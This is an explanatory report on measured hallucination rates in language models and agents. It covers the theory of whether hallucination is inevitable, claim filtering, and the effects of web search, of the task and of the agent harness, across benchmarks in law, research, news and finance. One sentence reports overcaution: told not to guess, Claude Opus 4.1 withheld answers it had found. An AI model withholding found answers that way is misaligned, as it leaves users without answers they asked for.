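Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. For any ground truth and any distribution of questions, enough correct training data brings the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level. Their proof uses a program that memorizes question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty string for everything else. The program needs an impractically large amount of data, because it must have seen nearly every question that people are likely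 to ask. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible 20-character strings. The theorem shows that diagonalization doesn't imply a high error rate, but it isn't evidence that real models have a low one.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) analyzes the error rate of a program that sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must keep producing new valid strings. For some collections of possible sets, the program can't avoid making infinitely many errors, but their share of its output can fall to zero. For others, it can't achieve an error rate below 100%. The lowest achievable error rate therefore depends on what the system has to learn, and we can't infer from the worst case how often an agent will be wrong about company revenues.

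### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. Their system combines a database of questions and verified answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, with a calculator that handles well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It answers from these two sources and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct and the system matches questions to entries correctly, its hallucination rate is zero.

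None of the theorems rules out this system. It isn't calibrated, because ordinary text contains far more than database entries and sums, so the bounds for calibrated models don't apply to it. Diagonalization is an even weaker objection. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge and tools, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They maintain that a model trained only on examples is wrong under some possible ground truth if it answers any question it hasn't seen. But a calculator's answer to 3 + 8 could be wrong only if the true sum were something other than 11.

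So the theorems apply to models that must answer or must imitate the statistics of ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable because a system that can abstain can reach a hallucination rate of zero. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

Abstaining reduces coverage, and theory does limit how much coverage is possible without errors. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that replies "yes", "no" or "abstain" to yes-or-no questions. In one example, the question is whether a mathematical statement is provable from a fixed set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the program should say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every statement the axioms refute.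 It could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, and it would eventually find one if either existed. But some statements have neither, so the search would never end. A program that always replies has to stop at some point, and no computable rule for stopping gets every provable and refutable statement right.

The limit doesn't apply in some domains, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can determine whether any statement is true or false. Imamura also notes that his theorem covers only worst cases and is not an estimate of how often real systems err.

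In practice, uncertainty about facts usually limits coverage long before computability does. For example, a hypothetical agent might face 1,000 questions, with a 99.9% chance of being right on each of 600, a 95% chance on each of 250 and a 60% chance on each of the last 150.

| Questions the agent answers | Coverage | Expected false answers | False, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 73 | 7.3% |
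| The 850 with at least a 95% chance | 85% | 13 | 1.5% |
| The 600 with a 99.9% chance | 60% | 0.6 | 0.1% |

This agent can reach 0.1% by declining 40% of its work, but only if it knows which questions belong in which group. If it is right on only 99% of the questions it considers nearly certain, the last row has six false answers instead of 0.6, and the rate is 1%. Declining more questions then helps only if the agent can tell which of the remaining 600 it is most likely to get wrong.

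### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

An answer with many claims doesn't have to be accepted or rejected whole. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a method that deletes the least certain claims until the rest meet a chosen error rate. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a margin of safety for new ones. The method works as follows:

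1. Collect n questions similar to those the system will face, and have the model answer them. This is the calibration set.
2. Split every answer into claims, and give each claim a confidence score. The best score in their trials came from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many repeated the claim.
3. Have people check which claims are true. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff at which every claim that survives is true, and stays so at any higher cutoff.
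4. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the n cutoffs from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff and merge the rest.

With 99 calibration answers and α = 10%, the method uses the 90th cutoff. A new answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99 old ones, so there is at least a 90% chance that the cutoff is high enough for it. In general, the whole answer contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any model and any way of scoring claims, but poor scoring makes the method delete more true claims along with the false ones.

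Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three collections. About a quarter to a third of the original short biographies were free of false claims. The method raised that share to about 80% by deleting around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of answers without false claims from 78% to 93% by deleting about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by roughly 15 percentage points by deleting about a tenth of the claims.

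The remaining biographies were shorter and vaguer. One, on the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, lost his date and place of birth and a line about prize nominations, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. At a strict enough setting, the method can delete the entire answer, and the guarantee still holds because an empty answer contains no false claims.

The guarantee is an average over all questions and all possible calibration sets, so a system can meet it while being nearly perfect on famous people and poor on obscure ones. With so few questions, the share of correct answers also varied by chance. It had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points when the researchers repeatedly split their data in half, setting the cutoff on one half and testing on the other.

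The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that new cases and calibration cases are statistically interchangeable. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a violation of this assumption by setting the cutoff with claims from GPT-4 and applying it to answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some ways of scoring claims were robust to the change, but they kept far fewer true claims. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that the assumption can also fail less visibly, when the questions stay the same but the operator changes the settings the model runs with. With an agent, the assumption has many chances to fail, because the agent's harness, its tools and the web pages it reads all change over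 time.

For a rate near zero, building the calibration set becomes a large part of the work. The guarantee requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), so a response-level rate of 1% needs at least 99 hand-checked answers, 0.1% needs 999 and 0.01% needs 9,999. At these minimum sizes, the method has to use the highest cutoff in the set. A single false claim that the model repeated with complete confidence could make the method delete nearly everything from every future answer.

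## How far does searching for sources lower the rate?

Search greatly lowers the hallucination rate when a single web page states the answer. It helps less when an agent must make detailed claims about an obscure subject and cite a source for each. With search, models from 2025 got about 5% of short factual questions wrong. In a harder test that required citations, roughly 30% to 50% of their claims about research and medicine failed a check against the cited source.

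### Short questions with one answer

Searching lowers the rate most on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, got 55% of the questions right from memory and 40% wrong. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it got 95.1% right with web search. That is close to the highest possible score, since about 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong.

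OpenAI's o3 got 46% of the questions wrong from memory and 4.6% wrong with search, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It attempted every question both times, so the tenfold drop doesn't come from abstaining more.

These questions suit search because each has one short answer that some page is likely to state outright, so the agent has little to interpret or combine. Even so, 4.6% is well above 1%, the loosest of the three thresholds for a near-zero rate. Errors in the test also make it unclear how much of the 4.6% reflects real mistakes by the agent.

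Search also seems to narrow the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores on Google's FACTS benchmark, which has separate questions for models working from memory and models with search. From memory, Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% right, GPT-5 55.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%. With search, the scores were 73.2%, 77.7% and 83.8%. The questions differ, so the increases don't measure the effect of search. But the gap between the best and worst of the three shrank from 46 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if search supplied facts that the weaker models didn't know.

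### Longer answers

OpenAI also compared longer answers with and without search. The answers were detailed responses about concepts or particular objects, such as people and places (LongFact), and biographies of notable people (FActScore). To grade them, OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each answer and check them with a browser. The figures below give the share of claims that were wrong and come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

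| Test | GPT-5-thinking from memory | GPT-5-thinking with search | o3 from memory | o3 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search cut the error rate of both models by about three-quarters on biographies, but by less than half on LongFact. LongFact's subjects are usually well documented, so much of what a search would find is material the models already learned in training.

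Search also didn't make up for differences in how accurately the models write. On LongFact's questions about objects, the older GPT-4o got 1.1% of claims wrong from memory, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, an excerpt from an article in *Nature*. With search, o3 got 5.1% wrong.

Even at a rate of 1.0% per claim, about a third of biographies with 40 claims would contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent.

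GPT-5-thinking made more errors on questions like those people ask ChatGPT. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of its claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The chart has no figures without search, so we can't tell from it how much search affected these rates.

OpenAI's later figures aren't comparable with these. In the figures published with GPT-5.2, which AIGazine lists, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims is a quarter of what it was in the earlier figures, but its share of responses with a major error is 1.5 times as high. OpenAI must have changed the questions, the grader or the model, so the difference between the earlier 4.5% of claims and GPT-5.2 Thinking's 0.8% doesn't show how much the rate fell.

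OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. Astra's 4.2% probably concerns the model's own capabilities, so it is weak evidence about the effect of search.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The instructions require a citation beside every factual claim.

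In law, research and medicine, the grader takes up to five claims from each answer. It checks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and whether that source supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues graded conversations from only 100 of the opening questions in each field, which gave up to 1,500 claims per field for each model.

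Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader instead checks them for software packages, functions and settings that don't exist. A response containing even one of these counts as a hallucination. HalluHard's average therefore combines three claim-level rates with one response-level rate.

| Field | Opus 4.5 from memory | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking from memory | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
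|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average rate and lowered GPT-5.2-thinking's by a little under a third. Most of the improvement was in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose slightly in law and Opus's rose slightly in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

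More reasoning had at least as much effect as search on GPT-5.2's legal answers. Without search, its hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning turned off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. High effort without search gave a rate about ten points lower than medium effort with search. The rate without search rose from low to medium effort, which is another reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

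Fan and colleagues reported the two checks separately for the research questions. With search, the share of Opus's claims that failed the check on the source's existence and details fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The second share includes nearly all the claims in the first, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the first share from the share of all claims that were hallucinated gives the share that cited a real source that didn't support them.

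| Model, research questions | No such source, or wrong details | Real source, no support | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking replaced most of its bad references with real ones, but the share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them hardly changed. Some claims that used to have an invented source now had a real one that didn't support them.

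In one such failure from the test, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The reference is correct, but the claim contradicts it. According to the paper, SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

Fan and colleagues attribute many of these failures to PDFs. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model may then have a title and a search summary, but not the page with the method or result it describes. Opus cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, which probably explains much of the difference between them. If so, a harness that opened PDFs could lower the rate without any change to the model.

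HalluHard counts false claims as hallucinations, but also true claims with the wrong source and claims that their source supports only in part. For legal citations, a wrong page number is enough. These rules make the rates much higher than a count of false claims alone would, which is one reason the same generation of models could score about 1% on FActScore and 30% or more on HalluHard.

The models have also improved since the test. GPT-5-thinking, released in August 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 64.8% without search, and GPT-5.2-thinking, released that December, had a rate of 53.8%. Models from late 2026 would probably have even lower rates.

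### Later questions and obscure subjects

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes because it reads the whole conversation before each answer. They found some direct evidence in the research conversations without search, where GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later.

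However, Opus repeated only 10 of 256 references, so copying can't account for much of any increase in its rate. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure details than the opening ones. But the rate fell in programming, where conversations usually moved from a broad request to one function or one unusual case.

Models had trouble with obscure subjects even in short answers. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about real but obscure things and others about invented ones. One question is about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another is about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented work. Models tended to abstain on the invented works and papers but guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work appears in the training text a few times, enough to make a guess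 seem worthwhile but too few to make it reliable.

The programming results fit this pattern. GPT-5 invented a package or function in 28.7% of its responses about Python, a widely used language, and in 62.0% of those about Elixir, a much less common one. GPT-5.2-thinking had lower rates for both languages with search than without it, but its rate with search was still higher for Elixir (18.0%) than for Python (11.3%).

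This limits what we can learn about a system with search from a test on famous subjects. Users may rely on search most for obscure facts, where there are fewer web pages and the model knows less, so it is less able to notice a bad page.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that connect language models to databases of cases and statutes. They found hallucinations in roughly 17% to 33% of answers, although some companies had advertised such tools as "hallucination-free". The figures describe early versions of the tools, so they are poor evidence about current products, but they show that access to a database of real cases was not enough to justify the advertising.

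HalluHard is more recent, and 200 of its 250 legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used. With web search, 33.0% of Opus's legal claims and 35.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's failed at least one of the two checks. These percentages are shares of claims rather than answers, and they come from general models searching the web rather than specialized tools with a legal database, so they don't show that legal AI has failed to improve.

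In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Models without search are especially prone to inventing sources. According to Human Progress, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong in a test without internet access, although it invented or garbled half as many as GPT-4o.

A program can catch an invented case by looking up its citation in a complete database. The citation *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), for example, gives the parties, the volume and series of reports, the first page and the year. If no case in the database matches those details, the program can reject the citation before anyone reads the answer, without needing to understand the law.

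Checking that the case supports an argument is much harder. Suppose an agent cites *Brown* for each of these statements:

- "Racial segregation in public schools is unconstitutional." The decision supports this directly.
- "*Brown* itself banned racial segregation in all public facilities." The decision concerned schools, and later cases dealt with other facilities. A careful reader can find the error, but a search for the case's name and number can't.
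- "*Brown* forbids school districts to consider race when they assign pupils in order to integrate schools." The justices of the US Supreme Court disagreed over this in 2007, and both sides relied on *Brown*.

All three statements pass the lookup because they share the same citation. To judge whether the decision supports a statement, a checker has to read it, separate the ruling from the surrounding discussion, and decide how far the ruling extends to other facts. The checker also has to find out whether a later court overruled the decision. A database can help with some of these steps, but others require legal judgment, and competent lawyers may disagree.

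HalluHard's figures give a rough estimate of how much the lookup would help. If a perfect program deleted every claim about research that cited a nonexistent source or got a source's details wrong, Opus's rate with search would fall from 29.6% to about 24% of the remaining claims, and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 52.6% to about 49%. An agent using such a program could meet a near-zero threshold for invented sources and still misdescribe many real ones.

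Counts of court filings with invented citations miss much of the harm that AI errors do in court. An opposing lawyer can discover in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but citing a real case that doesn't quite support the argument may look like ordinary bad lawyering rather than an AI error.

### News from the same day

News is a good test of search because the models can't have learned the latest facts in training. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about BBC stories on each of 14 days in February 2026. The 2,100 questions came from BBC services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five possible answers and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation.

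With search, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Turning search off lowered accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. Without search, the models still got 51% to 61% right, compared with 20% for random guessing, partly because they could infer the answer from what they knew about the people and events involved.

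Multiple-choice questions make the models look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Suzgun and colleagues later gave the chatbots one day's questions both with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy was 86.9% with the choices and about 70% without them. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest drop, at 11 points. Some of the extra failures may have been abstentions, so they may not all be hallucinations.

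The causes of the errors are more useful than the overall score for judging how much search can help. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify all 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found no adequate source, and in another 32.7% it had found a source on the right subject that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading a correct source. The chatbots were good at copying an answer from the right page, so most of the possible improvement lies in finding that page.

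For example, a question based on a BBC Hindi article asked what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India. The article gave 7%, but English-language sources gave 10% to 12%, and models answered with those figures. Suzgun and colleagues don't consider such an answer a hallucination in the usual sense, because the model reported the figure in its source. In the terms used here, the answer is grounded but wrong for the question.

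An answer can be marked wrong and still be true. The test marks an answer wrong when it doesn't match the BBC's figure, but other sources may have counted different groups or years. The error rates therefore include some disagreements between sources, where the model lost points without inventing anything. Such an answer still doesn't help a user who wanted the figure from a particular report.

*AgenticFinBench* found that Astra hallucinated in 0.9% of its responses when it could search, but the benchmark does not count errors that come from a source. In the BBC test, taking details from the wrong source caused about a third of all errors. Astra's rate is therefore good evidence that a recent model with search seldom invents financial facts, but weaker evidence that an analyst would find only 0.9% of the responses wrong.

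Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they often found English pages instead of the local reports. English Wikipedia was the site they cited most often for Hindi questions. The test may exaggerate the gap because BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which were harder in every language, and because all the searches came from servers in the United States. Accuracy was still lower in Hindi when Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic.

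Legal and commercial restrictions also affect which pages a search tool can reach. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of its responses, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. Most of the models' right answers therefore came from other publications that carried the same facts. If only one outlet has covered a local story, there may be no other source to use.

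A citation is also not a good sign that an answer is right. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its responses but ranked fifth of six in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, and ranked third. The test covered six models, too few to rule out a connection between citing and accuracy, but it gives no good evidence of one.

Search helped much less when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 English questions and added "insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The relevant article described the nine people who died, and a wrong option repeated that description word for word, so a model could find the article, match the words and still give an answer about the wrong people.

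| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions with search | Noticed the false premise | Accuracy with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 59% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | between 88% and 96% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 36% | 19% |

The ordinary questions in this comparison cover only the four days of the false-premise test. The altered questions were deliberately misleading, so the results don't show how often chatbots fail when people make natural mistakes. But they show that finding a relevant page and checking the user's assumptions are different tasks. Claude noticed most of the false premises but still chose a wrong answer more than half the time.

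## How much does the rate depend on the harness and the task?

When 18 agents answered the same 230 financial requests, the share of responses with a hallucination ranged from 0.9% to 47.0%. Differences between the models explain much of that range, but one model's rate more than tripled from one harness to another. The complexity of the request made less difference.

These figures come from *AgenticFinBench*, the source of GPT-6 Astra's 0.9%. It tested 18 pairings of model and harness on the same 230 requests, which produced 4,140 responses. The researchers selected the requests from the logs of real services, and most are in Chinese. They range from questions about a single fact, such as whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are two different funds, to complex work, such as a full valuation of a company. None has a reference answer. The requests are not a random sample of what people ask, because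 the researchers excluded those for guaranteed returns and price predictions and chose some of the others by hand.

### The two-stage audit

The researchers had no reference answers, so they had to check the responses claim by claim. A language model first split each response into separate factual claims, leaving out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. A second model, the auditor, then checked every claim in two stages.

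In the first stage, the auditor searched the trace for support. Retrieved text, tool results and calculations from retrieved numbers counted as support, but the agent's own reasoning did not. The trace had to support the whole claim, including details such as the period and the unit.

In the second stage, the auditor judged whether the claim was true. It could reuse reliable material from the trace, and it searched for official documents and primary data when that material wasn't enough. To refute a claim, it had to cite contradicting evidence for the same company and period. A claim with no clear evidence either way stayed unverified. In both stages, the auditor's verdicts matched those of financial experts about 92% of the time.

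| Outcome | Does the trace support it? | Does outside evidence? | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any verdict | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970. The agent copied this from reading notes on a book that gives about 2.5%. |
| True but untraceable | No | Confirms it | The cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and the return that investors demand. |
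| Unverified | No | Leaves it open | Prime property yields 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high. |
| Hallucinated | No | Refutes it | Shares in Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year. |

Only the last outcome counts as a hallucination. Between 43% and 91% of the claims with no support in the trace were true, depending on the pairing.

### Traceable answers and true answers

Hallucinations made up 0.03% to 2.38% of an agent's claims. Astra, running on OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, had the lowest rate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, had one of the highest response-level rates when run on Pi, a publicly available harness, but its claims were much easier to trace than Astra's.

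| | Astra on Codex CLI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 32 | 127 |
| Responses with a hallucination | 0.9% | 41.7% |
| Hallucinated claims | 0.03% | 0.62% |
| True but untraceable claims | 14.78% | 1.48% |
| False, as a share of untraceable claims the auditor could settle | 0.2% | 29.5% |

Part of the gap in the share of responses with a hallucination comes from response length. If DeepSeek had written 32 claims per response at the same claim-level rate, about 18% of its responses would have contained a hallucination, assuming independent errors. A second reason, shown in the last row of the table, is that DeepSeek rarely went beyond its sources but was often wrong when it did. Astra added far more from memory, such as the definition of the cost of capital, and nearly all the additions that the auditor could confirm or refute were true.

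An agent's traceability is therefore a poor indicator of how often it makes things up, though traceability still matters to anyone who has to document an answer.

### One model on several harnesses

Three models ran on the same three harnesses, which allows a comparison of the two influences. The third harness is called DSH.

| Model | Harness | Claims per response | Responses with a hallucination | True but untraceable claims | Responses with no recorded tool call |
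|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 46 | 3.0% | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pi | 49 | 2.6% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DSH | 47 | 7.4% | 35.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Codex CLI | 49 | 13.5% | 17.3% | 56.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pi | 56 | 10.9% | 12.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | DSH | 47 | 21.7% | 46.9% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex CLI | 70 | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
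| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Pi | 127 | 41.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DSH | 82 | 31.3% | 17.3% | 6.1% |

After adjusting for differences between questions, the harness accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation in true but untraceable claims, and the model for 8.8%. The rest came from particular combinations of model, harness and question.

That result concerns traceability and doesn't apply to hallucinations. In a simpler calculation on the nine response-level hallucination rates in the table, the model accounts for about 64% of the variation and the harness for 13%. In the same calculation on the nine untraceable rates, the model accounts for 33% and the harness for 59%. One plausible reason is that the harness strongly affects how much an agent retrieves, while the model determines how often the agent is wrong about what it didn't retrieve.

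Large differences between harnesses can result from differences in answer length. DeepSeek's claim-level rate was almost the same on DSH (0.61%) as on Pi (0.62%), but its response-level rate was ten percentage points higher on Pi, where its answers were 50% longer. On Codex CLI, its answers were shorter and both rates were lower, with a claim-level rate of 0.26%.

The comparison can't show which part of a harness caused a difference, because several parts changed together. On Pi, DeepSeek was instructed to search when needed and to cite its sources, while DSH gave it only the question and default instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had special finance tools on Codex CLI but not on the other two harnesses. Each pairing of model and harness answered each request only once, so the variation in its rate between runs is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates of 3.0% and 2.6% differ by a single response.

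Rerunning an agent can change its results as much as switching its harness does. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models on three coding harnesses, then reran them with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the pass-or-fail result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning. Some pairings showed real differences, but their direction depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. The study measured pass rates, but unchanged reruns would also help in a study of hallucination. DeepSeek's rise from 13.0% to 41.7% is probably too large for chance alone to explain.

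A harness can also change how often an agent answers at all. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models on five harnesses, running each pairing three times on 107 medical tasks. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in success, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and reruns for 18%. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points across harnesses, but the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. With one model, the harness ZeroClaw hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

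Instructions in the harness can have a similar effect. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that telling agents not to guess lowered the accuracy of some models. Claude Opus 4.1 withheld answers it had found because it was uncertain whether the evidence was sufficient. Such an instruction could lower the hallucination rate just by making agents answer fewer questions.

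Some harnesses run several copies of a model and combine their work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) measured hallucination in the reasoning these systems give for their answers. In one arrangement, three copies act as specialists, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support. In another, the copies debate for two rounds.

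Jang and colleagues compared three such arrangements with a single agent, using four models and three tasks. Of the 36 comparisons, 12 showed a difference in hallucination rate clearly larger than chance. All four decreases came from GPT-5.4-mini, and the eight increases came from the other three models. On medical exam questions, 15.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's claims were hallucinations when it worked alone, compared with 29.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. No arrangement changed either figure by more than 5.3 percentage points. The models were mostly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the size of these differences may not hold for frontier models. But Jang and colleagues measured hallucination directly, and also found that the model mattered more than the system around it.

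### Tools the agent didn't use

An agent can have a search tool and still answer from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool call in 56.5% of its responses on Codex CLI, compared with 5.7% on Pi.

The 56.5% probably overstates how often Opus answered without tools. Opus ran on Codex CLI through an adapter that translated between OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. An answer written without tools should have almost no traceable claims. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI, 7.0% of responses had no recorded call and the same share had no traceable claim. For Opus, only 8.3% of responses had no traceable claim, so the records probably missed many of its calls.

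Opus seems to have a different problem on DSH. It made no recorded tool call in 33.0% of its responses, but 58.7% of them contained no traceable claim. So in at least a quarter of its responses, Opus called a tool but wrote nothing that the auditor could trace to the result.

Making more calls doesn't by itself reduce hallucination. Astra made a median of 3 calls per response, while DeepSeek made 75 on Codex CLI and hallucinated far more often. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models search at the right times by having them describe 500 subjects taken from real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched in 32% of cases and scored 0.85. Picking the better of the search and no-search answers for each subject in hindsight would have scored 0.94, with searches in 39% of cases.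 GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but often for the wrong subjects.

Smaller models often skip searches they need. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan et al., 2026) counted a search as necessary if a model answered the question wrongly at least once in ten attempts from memory. Four small open models skipped a necessary search on 16% to 20% of all questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models' internal states often contained a detectable sign that a tool was necessary, even when the model didn't call one. Developers may therefore be able to build a harness that detects this sign and starts the search itself.

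### Simple and complex requests

*AgenticFinBench* sorts its requests into four levels of complexity. Averaged over the 18 pairings, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 12.2% for direct retrieval, the lowest level, to 19.6% for research and decision design, the highest. The lowest level has only ten requests, so the 12.2% is imprecise. Still, 16 of the 18 pairings hallucinated more often on the upper two levels than on the lower two.

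Complex requests probably also lead to longer answers, which could account for some of the rise. The rate varied by type of work too, and requests to compare investments had the highest average, 22.5%.

About 36% of claims on the two simpler levels were true but untraceable, compared with 16% and 13% on the two more complex levels. Agents apparently answered many simple questions from memory and did more research for the complex ones. They still hallucinated less on the simple questions, presumably because the models knew those facts well.

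*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on Chinese law, also varied both the task and the harness. It gave five general models the same legal research tools under three frameworks, or ways of organizing an agent's steps, and also tested three specialized legal models. The grader read the whole trace and looked for 27 types of error, including false statements of law and procedural errors such as misreading a tool's output.

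Between 89.0% and 98.7% of runs contained at least one error. Errors about the law or the facts of the case appeared in nearly all runs on open-ended case analysis, but in 82% of runs on questions of legal knowledge. The framework affected how often some procedural errors occurred. With GPT-5.4, the share of runs containing such an error ranged from 46% to 67% across frameworks, while the share with a legal error stayed between 90% and 91%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither share varied by more than three percentage points.

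These rates are much higher than the financial ones mainly because the study counted many more kinds of error, including omissions and faulty reasoning, even when the final answer was right. The researchers also kept a closed question only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts. This removed the easy closed questions, which probably narrowed the gap between closed and open-ended tasks.

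### Astra's 0.9%

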